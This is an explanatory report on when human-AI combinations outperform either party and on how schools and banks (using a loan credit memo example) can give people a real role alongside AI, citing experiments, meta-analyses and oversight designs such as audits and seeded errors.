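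Some institutions have stopped trying to control AI in every assignment. In 2025, the University of Sydney began dividing assessments into two kinds. Students take *secure* assessments under supervision, and the teacher decides whether they may use AI. In *open* assessments, they may use it. The university relies on the secure assessments to certify what graduates can do. This approach removes unenforceable rules and many of the false accusations they lead to. It doesn't make students do the open work themselves, so it depends on them seeing how that work connects to the secure assessments.

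### Grading the whole task with AI

The opposing view is that schools should teach students to do whole tasks with AI and grade them on the result. Graduates will work with AI, and an employer will care whether a report is right. A ban on AI also takes away the explanations that helped the students at Middlebury.

Some evidence supports assignments designed for AI from the start. *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024) describes a course that replaced rote lists of problems with interactive exercises in a custom version of ChatGPT. Students studied for longer and did better on the quizzes that followed. The AI replaced the worksheet rather than the student's work, so this supports teaching with AI more than it supports grading what students and AI produce together.

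If teachers grade the joint product, they have to make sure the grade depends on the student. An essay that any student could get from a single prompt would earn everyone the same mark. Teachers can instead set a larger project that requires students to define the question, check the AI's claims and decide what to leave out. But students need knowledge to do those things well. When GPT Base made arithmetic mistakes in the Turkish experiment, students' practice scores fell, although they could have caught many of the mistakes themselves. A student who has always worked with AI may never learn enough to supervise it.

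Schools also have to decide which skills students should still practice without AI. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that they may choose badly, because AI tends to make the same skills easier to teach and less valuable at work. A school that looks only at test results would then spend more time on skills that employers need less. The evidence is thin for such a large claim. Peterson compared 20 educators' ratings of how far AI would help teach various skills with a language-model index of how far AI would replace those skills, and found that the two tended to rise together. He also warns that schools may neglect persistence, which students build by struggling with hard problems, and this would make some exercises worth doing by hand even if nobody would ever pay for the result.

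The following estimates of staff time for each approach assume a course with 200 students and leave out marking. The minutes are illustrative, but teachers did prepare 57 problems for the Turkish experiment.

| Approach | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised exam | Two hours, one supervisor for every 50 students | 8 |
| Oral defence for everyone | 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Oral defence for a random fifth | 15 minutes each | 10 |
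| Reading draft records | 10 minutes each | 33 |
| Preparing a guarded tutor | 20 minutes for each of 57 problems | 19 |

The exam takes little staff time per student because one person can watch many students at once. The tutor takes a lot of preparation, but a school can reuse the material each year and share it with others. Each oral defence takes as much staff time as the last, so a university with large classes may be able to hold them only for a sample of students or for a final project.

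Supervising the AI more closely takes more staff time. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial by Google and Eedi Labs with 165 students, in which a human tutor read each reply from an AI tutor and could edit it before the student saw it. Open projects with AI save that time, but the teacher has to read longer and more polished work, and she may have to redesign the project whenever a new model can do it from one prompt.

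## Whether a human share improves the result

A teacher may want a student to do the work even if that makes the essay worse, but an employer who keeps a person involved usually expects a better result. Whether the result is better depends on what the employer compares it with.

In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, while an AI system was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time, so the AI helped them a good deal but was more accurate on its own. The researchers used the same design for identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while people who saw the AI's prediction were right 90% of the time.

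*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses both tasks in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. It calls the result *human augmentation* if the combination does better than the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* if it does better than either the person or the AI alone. The combination achieved augmentation but not synergy on the hotel reviews, and achieved both on the birds.

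When the law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a task to AI, the useful benchmark is augmentation, meaning that the human and AI together do better than the human alone. Otherwise the combination has to beat the better of the two, since an organisation could use that one alone. The organisation therefore needs to know which is better, but in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that many organisations overestimate the systems they already have. Randomised tests of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together would show which works best.

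### The average over many experiments

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores to put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale.

| Combination compared with | Cases | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 |
| Better of person and AI | All | −0.23 |
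| Better of person and AI | Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Better of person and AI | Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Better of person and AI | Person is stronger | +0.46 |
| Better of person and AI | AI is stronger | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.64 means the average combined result is better than about 74% of results from people working alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and isn't clearly different from zero, but it is clearly different from the loss for decision tasks.

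In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who follows the AI only some of the time, more or less at random, will score between what the person and the AI would each score alone, as people did with the hotel reviews. This explains why the combination does worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger, but not why it does better than the person alone when the person is stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the gain occurs because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

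Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect, compared with the better of the two working alone, was +0.22, but three experiments are too few to distinguish this from zero.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of their AI systems predicted or classified things and couldn't generate text. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks. Almost none of the experiments could have tested a system that writes a whole report.

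The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI only in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results shrinks that loss to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so most of them don't show whether the person improved on the AI.

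Human-AI combinations did better on both benchmarks when the people and the AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that divisibility matters, but it is only a correlation, and divisible tasks may differ from indivisible ones in other ways. The extracted data may also contain errors, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

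### When a weaker person still helps

Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 questions right and an AI system gets 80. If her 60 are all among the AI's 80, she can't improve on its score, because she is never right when it is wrong. But if their errors are unrelated, she is right on 12 of the 20 questions that the AI gets wrong. Together they would then score 92 if they always chose the right answer when either of them had it.

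To do that, she has to recognise which answer is right. She and the AI are both right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. On the other 44, only one is right, and 32 times it is the AI. If she chose by coin toss, the score would fall to 70. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly on more than 32 of the 44, or about 73%. The table shows how this changes with the AI's accuracy if she always gets 60 right and their errors stay unrelated.

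| AI gets right | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Score with perfect choices | Correct choices needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 24 | 84 | Over 50% |
| 80 | 12 | 32 | 92 | Over 73% |
| 95 | 3 | 38 | 98 | Over 93% |

If the person always chose the correct answer when either party had it, the result would improve on the better party's score by the smaller of the two middle columns. The better party already gets right every question that either can answer, except those that only the weaker one gets right. As the AI improves, there are fewer of these questions, and the person has to choose more accurately to gain anything from them.

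With an indivisible task such as a legal opinion, a person working with an AI can either choose between its answer and her own or rework the argument. The ceiling in the table applies only to choosing, since reworking the argument might produce something better than either answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the general point that a team's answer need not match what either party proposed alone.

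### Tests with language models

In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, reported a search for such gains on questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and the detection of deception. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with over 420 people recruited online, and tried three ways of sharing control:

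- A rule chose between the AI's answer and the people's answer according to how confident each was.
- People saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, before giving their own.
- The AI split a question into subtasks, passed those it was unsure about to people and assembled the final answer.

On 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI's answer 68.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was of little use in identifying them.

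Xu and colleagues tried the second and third methods only on questions where the AI was least confident. Seeing two suggestions raised people's accuracy on these from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, with no statistically significant improvement where it was wrong.

Splitting the questions seemed to help with some fact-finding and reading, but it failed on all 17 deception questions in this test. Xu and colleagues explain that the AI wrote subtasks for people to answer about a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive. Better instructions might fix this, though deception may also be hard to see in any single part of a conversation.

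The participants weren't experts, and GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest model available. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, chose 3,957 questions because both people and AI often err on them. Groups of three people answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0%. By the arithmetic above, choosing correctly on just over 55% of the questions where only one was right would have been enough to beat Sonnet.

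The selection rules that Shi and colleagues tried mostly did not beat the better party. Even when they used the rule that turned out best in each of 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source, the average result was 0.3 points below the better party's.

With AI help, people's errors also became more like the AI's. When Google's Gemini split up the task and suggested answers to the parts, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the help had worked, although the people had become less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't establish that the help caused these changes.

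Adding people's answers to a model's could improve accuracy more than adding a second model's. On a separate set of test questions, choosing perfectly between people's answers and either model's would have given 78% to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and Gemini's. The two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people.

Human-AI combinations sometimes outperform both parties. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made stock decisions after seeing a language model's recommendation, which drew on an optimisation algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than whichever did better, the model or people who had only the algorithm's advice. This is an exception to the average result, but the experiment used only three stock-control problems, so it doesn't show how common such gains are.

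### Taking turns in a maze

In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the AI decided when to involve the person. A person and a language model each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the nearby cells. Only one figure could move per turn, so the model either moved its own figure or gave the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction.

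The researchers varied who started closer to the exit. They also tested each model alone. In these solo tests, the model always started five moves from the exit and had at most ten turns.

| Model | Finished alone | First turn to person, equal distances | First turn to person, person closer | Team finished, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
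| Command A+ | 100% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 55% | 42.5% | 45% |

The three strong models left the person out when she had no advantage and usually involved her when she did. A low human share can therefore be a sensible division of labour. Command R, an older and much weaker model, involved people often but not selectively.

In the trials where the person started closer to the exit, she was five moves away and the model was seven. Teams with GPT 5.6 Sol or Qwen finished in 5.2 to 5.5 turns on average, fewer than either model would have needed alone. Nobody tested the person alone, so this doesn't establish synergy. She also contributed mostly her position, since the models almost always suggested a direction when they gave her a turn.

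The maze is a favourable case for sharing because passing a turn carries no penalty and the new player can start from the current position. The evidence is also limited. Li and colleagues treat their comparisons as descriptive, and four of them played as the human partners in all 480 games.

### Two unpublished research questions

Research is much harder to share turn by turn, because the next experiment depends on how someone interprets the last one's results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input differs from its training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and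 separate computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

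A person might have improved these papers by deciding when a test was convincing and when to start again. To do that well, she would have had to follow the experiments closely, which takes much more work than approving a finished draft. But the study didn't include a team of people and agents, so we can't tell how much she would have added. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. We can learn little from only two questions about how often agents would fail at other research.

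### Keeping a person when average quality does not rise

The argument against a token human role is that it costs money and can make the work worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already better than people at a decision, adding a person has repeatedly lowered quality unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. A reviewer's approval of every decision can also falsely reassure managers, who may see less need to test the AI even if the reviewer misses most of its errors. If the reviewer can't tell good output from bad, the organisation would do better to spend her salary on testing.

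Keeping a person involved can also be worthwhile even when she lowers average quality. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful. Suppose an AI system makes four errors in 100 cases. Three do 1 unit of harm each and the fourth does 100, for a total of 103. A person who can overrule the system adds three errors of 1 unit each but catches the severe one half the time. On average, the number of errors rises from 4 to 6.5, but the total harm falls from 103 to 56.

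This works only if the reviewer recognises severe errors, and she may stop looking if she almost never sees one. People can be good at recognising them, though. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people without AI help correctly judged 89.7% of a set of detailed, unsafe plans for AI agents. With the two kinds of AI help, the figures were 81.2% and 84.9%.

A person may also be involved to make the decision legitimate. Someone facing prison may accept a decision from a judge who has listened to her and can explain it, but not from a machine with a better record. Experiments that score accuracy don't measure this benefit, which depends on the judge being able to reach a different decision from the machine's.

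Finally, an organisation may accept somewhat worse work today so that its staff can still do the job when the AI fails. Skills fade without practice, which is a reason to have staff do some tasks entirely by themselves, though neither meta-analysis measured whether people keep their skills.

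## Design choices that give people a real part at work

An organisation that has a good reason to keep a person involved still has to arrange the work so that person can change the result. Banks face this problem with the credit memo, a document that describes a borrower, forecasts whether it can repay and recommends approving or declining a loan.

Suppose a furniture maker asks for a $2 million loan to build a warehouse. An AI system reads the accounts, builds a forecast and writes a 30-page memo recommending approval. A loan officer receives the finished memo and either approves it or sends it back. According to the forecast, the firm will have $560,000 a year to cover loan payments of $400,000, or 1.4 times what it needs. But $200,000 of that comes from one customer, and the officer has heard that this customer is looking for a cheaper supplier. Without that customer, the firm would have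 only 0.9 times what it needs. The customer's contract appears in a footnote on page 19 of the memo, and the approval screen has no question about it.

### Decision points

The bank could change the process in three ways. Before the AI writes anything, the officer decides what question the memo has to answer, such as whether the firm could repay if it lost its largest customer. The AI then lists the assumptions that affect the forecast most, and she sets their values. Finally, she writes her own recommendation before seeing the AI's.

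The parts of the memo still depend on each other, so the forecast, the risks and the loan conditions all have to change if she changes the assumption about the customer. But the AI can rewrite them in minutes. She makes the choices that the rest of the memo depends on, and doesn't have to fit a section of her own into the AI's text.

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chatbot use, in which people led the work and called on the AI as needed, with an arrangement in which the AI ran the work and asked people for preferences, knowledge and decisions. Half of the 32 participants planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half outlined stories. Each did one 15-minute task under each arrangement, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. Travel plans averaged 86.7% for accuracy when the AI ran the work and 72.7% when the participant did. Independent raters also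 preferred the AI-led story outlines, and the writers reported less mental effort when the AI led.

The experiment shows that people can contribute more by answering the right questions than by managing the whole process. Nobody tested whether their answers improved on what the AI would have done alone. Travellers know their own preferences better than any system does, while a loan officer has no such advantage on most assumptions. A person can also answer every question and still have little influence on the direction of the work, and some participants said they felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance.

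A bank can test whether the officer's answers matter by changing them and seeing whether the memo changes. The AI's choice of which assumptions to list is a harder problem. If it leaves out the customer's contract, the officer is no better off than with the footnote. She should see the borrower's file before the AI's list and be able to add her own assumptions.

If the three choices take 90 minutes per memo and a quick approval takes 20, ten memos a week require almost 12 more hours of her time. Each stop also adds a handover, which is a reason to have only three.

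Some professionals already keep the decisions for themselves. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes a ten-month trial by the security company eSentire and Australia's national science agency. In the trial, 45 cybersecurity analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine, low-risk work such as interpreting technical data. They asked for a recommendation in only 4% of the questions. The article relies heavily on an eSentire executive, and it doesn't report whether the analysts made better decisions.

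The same executive recommends breaking work into small tasks that someone can verify, such as summarising a set of logs. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a stricter rule for AI agents, that a task whose result nobody can verify should be split further until somebody can. They haven't tested this rule, and it helps least with indivisible tasks. The officer could verify every figure in the memo separately and still not know whether the loan is sound.

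### Judgement before advice

The officer writes her recommendation first so that her errors stay independent of the AI's. Suppose the AI's recommendation is right on 90 of 100 loans, the officer alone would be right on 80, and their errors are unrelated. They then disagree on 26 loans, which include eight of the AI's ten errors. If she sees the AI's recommendation first and three quarters of the time adopts it without thinking, they disagree on only six or seven loans, which include two of the AI's errors.

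A disagreement shows the bank which loans to review, but not who is right. The officer is wrong on 18 of the 26 disputed loans, so a rule that simply favours the officer would make the bank's decisions worse. The bank needs a second look at each file, perhaps by a colleague.

Some indirect evidence supports this ordering. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people's errors became more like the AI's when they had its help. Holstein and colleagues cite research that found less brain activity in people who used AI from the start than in people who worked alone first, although brain activity is a poor measure of decision quality. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, cite work by Dai and Singh in which using AI as a second opinion after a specialist had examined the patient reduced missed diagnoses by roughly 38% to 68%. The comparison was with using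 no AI, so the result doesn't establish that the specialist has to go first.

Committing to an answer before consulting the AI can also cause problems, because people may use the AI to defend that answer. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs of people hold video discussions with an AI agent. In one version, the agent stayed out of the call, and participants had to visit a private room to talk to it. This gave them time to talk without the agent and let them decide which of its ideas to bring back. But they also used the agent to support positions they already held, and they didn't notice it was persuading them because the persuasion looked like validation. A loan officer who writes "approve" and then asks the AI whether she is right may also mistake persuasion for validation.

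She also has to form her first judgement from the borrower's file, which takes much longer than reading the memo's summary. If she is short of time, she may just guess what the AI will recommend.

### Autonomous, collaborative and adversarial AI

One way to avoid mere validation is to have the AI argue against the officer. Afroogh and colleagues call this an *adversarial* role and distinguish it from two others. An *autonomous* AI does the task with little supervision, and an *assistive* or *collaborative* one shares the work with a person. They match the roles to tasks mainly by risk, meaning the harm an error could do, and complexity:

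| Role | Tasks it suits | Example from the paper | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk, simple | Approving routine requests for time off | Renewing a small overdraft |
| Collaborative | Moderate risk and complexity | Inspecting infrastructure | Reviewing an existing borrower's annual accounts |
| Adversarial | High risk, complex | Diagnosing a serious illness | Deciding on the $2 million loan |

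What the people involved want also matters. Parents may choose to read bedtime stories to their children even if an AI system could do it, because they value the closeness.

The framework doesn't consider whether a task is divisible, but this affects which roles are possible. The collaborative role requires separable subtasks, because each one goes to whichever partner does it better. In the adversarial role, the task can stay whole, because the officer writes the whole argument and the AI lists objections that don't have to fit into her text. For an indivisible task with high stakes, criticism may be the easiest thing for an AI to contribute without taking over.

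Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation in specific fields. They write that effective collaboration leaves no justification for people to work entirely without AI, but they also cite Dai and Singh's finding that doctors sometimes do better to avoid AI for patients at intermediate risk.

The adversarial role saves the bank less labour than the others because the officer has to build the argument herself. It can also fail if the AI system raises too many objections. The system can produce ten plausible objections to any loan, and an officer who sees ten every time may learn to dismiss them all. Asking for only the two strongest, with the documents that support them, would give her less to read and more substantial objections to answer.

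### Paying for independent judgement

Redesigning the task gives the officer an opportunity to think for herself, but it may not be worth her effort to take it. To correct for this, Holstein and colleagues derive a bonus that a person receives only when she works out the answer herself and gets it right:

bonus = cost of effort / her chance of being right

The analyst who spends 2.5 in effort on a report and is right 75% of the time would need a bonus of about 3.33. She would receive it three times out of four, so it would average 2.5, which just covers her effort. She would then accept a report only from an AI that is right at least 75% of the time, up from 57%.

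In their image-classification experiment, participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to follow that answer or classify the image themselves. A randomly chosen third of participants received no bonus, another third could earn one on every image, and the rest could earn a larger one only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers set the rates so that the maximum pay was the same for everyone.

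| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for a correct independent answer | None | 3p | 6p |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Followed the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

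The targeted bonus helped most on images that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The bonus on every image slightly lowered accuracy on these images and encouraged people to exploit the rules. Many chose to answer alone, then copied the answer the AI had just shown them and collected the bonus. Some matching answers were probably honest, since a person who studies an image can reach the same conclusion as the AI. But participants wrote that they chose to answer alone for the money even when they agreed with the AI.

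Anyone who copied the AI's answer this way counted as independent, so the fall in reliance from 50.5% to 13.0% is less impressive than it looks. The overall gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus is also small, at one percentage point or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that gain wouldn't be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The paper reports it as highly significant after giving more weight to participants whose results were measured more precisely.

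Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed, to account for speed, gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with no bonus. Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load. Employers who pay people a bonus to think will probably get less finished work from them.

A bank would find it harder to run such a scheme. The experimenters knew the right answer to every image, but a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. They also had a button that showed whether someone had followed the AI or answered alone. The bank can't tell this from the officer's approval of a finished memo, though it would help if she recorded her own recommendation before seeing the AI's. If the bank paid her for changing assumptions, she might change a few that make no difference.

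### Random deep audits

A bank can also use deep audits to check whether its officers are reviewing memos. In a deep audit, a second officer picks a memo at random and rebuilds its argument from the borrower's documents without seeing the first officer's conclusion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. Companies would track defects in randomly selected AI outputs, how severe they were, how long they took to find and what kind of human review each output had. A company could then compare the defects that remain after different kinds of review, but the paper doesn't report what happens when a company adopts the measure.

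Auditing whole memos takes a lot of time. Suppose 3% of approved memos contain a serious error. A bank that audits 20 of them has a 54% chance of finding no serious errors. Auditing 100 lowers that chance to about 5%, but if each audit takes four hours, that is 400 hours of skilled work.

Audits can do more with fewer cases if they also examine the process. This also avoids the contracting paradox, in which checking requires higher pay as the AI improves. Suppose checking a memo takes the officer effort worth 5, the bank audits one memo in ten, and an audit reveals whether she opened the source documents. If she loses 50 when an audit finds that she didn't, her expected loss from skipping the check is 5, which is enough to make checking worthwhile however reliable the AI is. This approach is weaker if she opens the documents without reading them.

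### Seeded errors

Reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare, even if they want to find them. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find. An officer who hasn't seen a bad memo for a year may likewise check less of each memo and stop sooner.

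Airports deal with this by planting targets. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that adds pictures of fictional guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, so screeners encounter threats more often, learn how well they are doing and can't assume that every bag is safe. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Airports have used the system mainly for training and monitoring. The probe-trial experiments test whether planted targets directly help people find other rare targets, including ones that look different, and whether this depends on feedback.

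Planted errors can also lower the pay a reviewer needs. In the earlier example, a reviewer who spent 5 in effort on each item needed pay of 500 when the AI made errors in 1% of items. If the firm plants errors in another 9% and withholds pay when she misses one, skipping the check puts her pay at risk about 10% of the time, so the required pay falls to about 50.

Planting a believable error in an indivisible document is much harder than adding a gun to an X-ray. If someone changes the furniture maker's revenue on page 6, the totals on page 12 no longer match, and the officer can find the mistake without thinking about the loan. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes this difficulty in a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them immediately. Good ones required deleting text,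 such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. A bank could remove the paragraph about the largest customer and see whether the officer asks about it.

Software teams can test automated checks in the same way. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person running the project recreated known failures to confirm that the tests caught them, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The paper also reports that the project's checks already covered 69 of 84 items on outside lists of security concerns. The other 15 show the limit of seeding, since people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

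A bank also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors before it makes the loan. If officers find most of these errors unrealistic, they may learn to spot them and miss the real ones.

### Limits on reviews and records of reasons

Incentives can't give a reviewer more time. If a proper review takes 90 minutes and a bank officer has 30 hours a week for reviews, she can do 20. A bank that sends her 60 memos a week leaves her half an hour for each. Limiting her to 20 forces the bank to hire more officers, slow the AI down or admit that the other 40 memos will go out unreviewed.

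Tomašev and colleagues suggest using the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can handle, to decide how many AI agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. They warn that people who receive too many requests for approval eventually approve them by habit, so the system should interrupt them only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. These proposals are untested, but a study of a software company by He and colleagues offers some indirect support. People there increasingly approved code without comment as their review load doubled, though nobody tested whether limiting the load would have prevented this.

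A limit also leaves open who checks the rest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. People may review those 50 carefully, but the result depends heavily on how AI systems choose them.

Written reasons give a later reader something to examine besides a signature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking experts to write a detailed rationale for each judgement or explain how it might turn out to be wrong. The eSentire executive quoted by ITPro wants a record of who or what started a piece of work, what evidence it used, what changed and who approved it. Such a record makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Neither source tests whether writing down reasons improves people's judgements.

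Records fail if the officer asks the AI to write her reasons. A short note she writes before seeing the AI's recommendation is harder to fake than a polished page she submits afterwards. For the furniture maker, she might write that she would decline the loan if the largest customer left, and that she has called the owner about the contract.

### Giving the whole task to one party openly

For many tasks, none of these measures is worth the time. A bank that renews thousands of small overdrafts can't have people make three choices in each renewal, and it gains little by having someone approve them all. An officer who approves 120 in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. Borrowers and regulators may believe that she judged every case, and if something goes wrong, she becomes the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

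The bank could instead give the renewals to the AI and name an owner. The owner decides which loans the AI may handle, studies the audits and complaints, and can stop the system, but she doesn't approve individual loans. This arrangement is more honest because her stated role matches what she does. She can explain why the bank relies on the AI and how it tests that reliance, whereas the officer with four minutes per loan can't explain most of her approvals. The owner can also spend her time looking for patterns across many loans, where problems such as discrimination are easier to see.

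Many organisations seem to lack such an owner. ITPro cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain, in which a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. It also cites a Wharton report that found no individual role was accountable for AI in a third of enterprises. A chief AI officer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since that person may know nothing about overdrafts.

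The owner must be free to use her authority to stop the system. If stopping it for a day costs the bank $200,000 and her bonus depends on loan volume, she will be reluctant to do so. The bank can help by agreeing in advance on what triggers a stop, such as two serious errors in a month's audits. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related rule for long chains of AI agents. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask a person for renewed authority. For a bank, this could mean that the AI stops whenever a loan falls outside the limits the owner set. The bank can't use open assignment where the borrower has a legal right to a human decision.

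Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving a person a whole task that an AI system would otherwise do, so that she keeps the skill to judge such work. Suppose an officer takes six hours to write a memo by hand and an hour and a half with the AI. If she writes one in ten by hand, ten memos take 19.5 hours instead of 15, or 30% more. The bank should choose at random which memos she writes by hand, because officers who choose for themselves may pick the easy ones.

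If the AI separately writes its own version of each of these memos, the bank can also compare the two recommendations and eventually see which was right. Writing one memo in ten may not be enough to maintain the officer's skill. The calculations in *The Institutional Window* suggest that she might need far more practice, though the result depends heavily on how much she learns from reading correct work.

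### What people enjoy

A bank could adopt every measure described so far and still leave the officer with a job she dislikes. AI may take over the parts of the work that people enjoy most and leave them to check its output. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) examines how much accuracy people would give up to avoid this.

Researchers asked 800 people in the United States to act as managers. Each assigned 63 projects to either an AI system or a human worker. For every project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the worker would be than the AI, in percentage points, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to each number, then divided the weight on accuracy by the weight on enjoyment.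 The result is an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that offset one percentage point of accuracy.

In the first experiment, with 200 participants, the worker had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than her usual task to offset a ten-point advantage in the AI's accuracy, an exchange rate of about 3.5. Participants gave more weight to enjoyment when the worker would dislike the project (a rate of 3.0) than when she would like it (4.1).

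The other 600 participants also saw whether a project had low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high. To keep an officer who is ten points less accurate on a high-stakes loan, the average manager would therefore want her to enjoy it about 61 points more than her usual work, compared with 30 points for a low-stakes loan.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, because companies may use such models to assign work. Most also weighed enjoyment, but their choices depended much more on the stakes than people's did. At low stakes, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. At high stakes, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy for five of the 21. A bank that lets a language model assign its loans could therefore treat its staff quite differently than a human manager would, depending on the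 model.

The pattern matters more than the exact numbers, because the enjoyment scale has no natural unit. Participants made hypothetical choices about strangers and knew in advance how accurate and happy each worker would be, while real managers have to guess both. Managers also have to consider that a person who dislikes her work may do it worse or leave. The experiment excluded these effects by stating that the accuracy figures already accounted for effort and by giving each project to a different worker.

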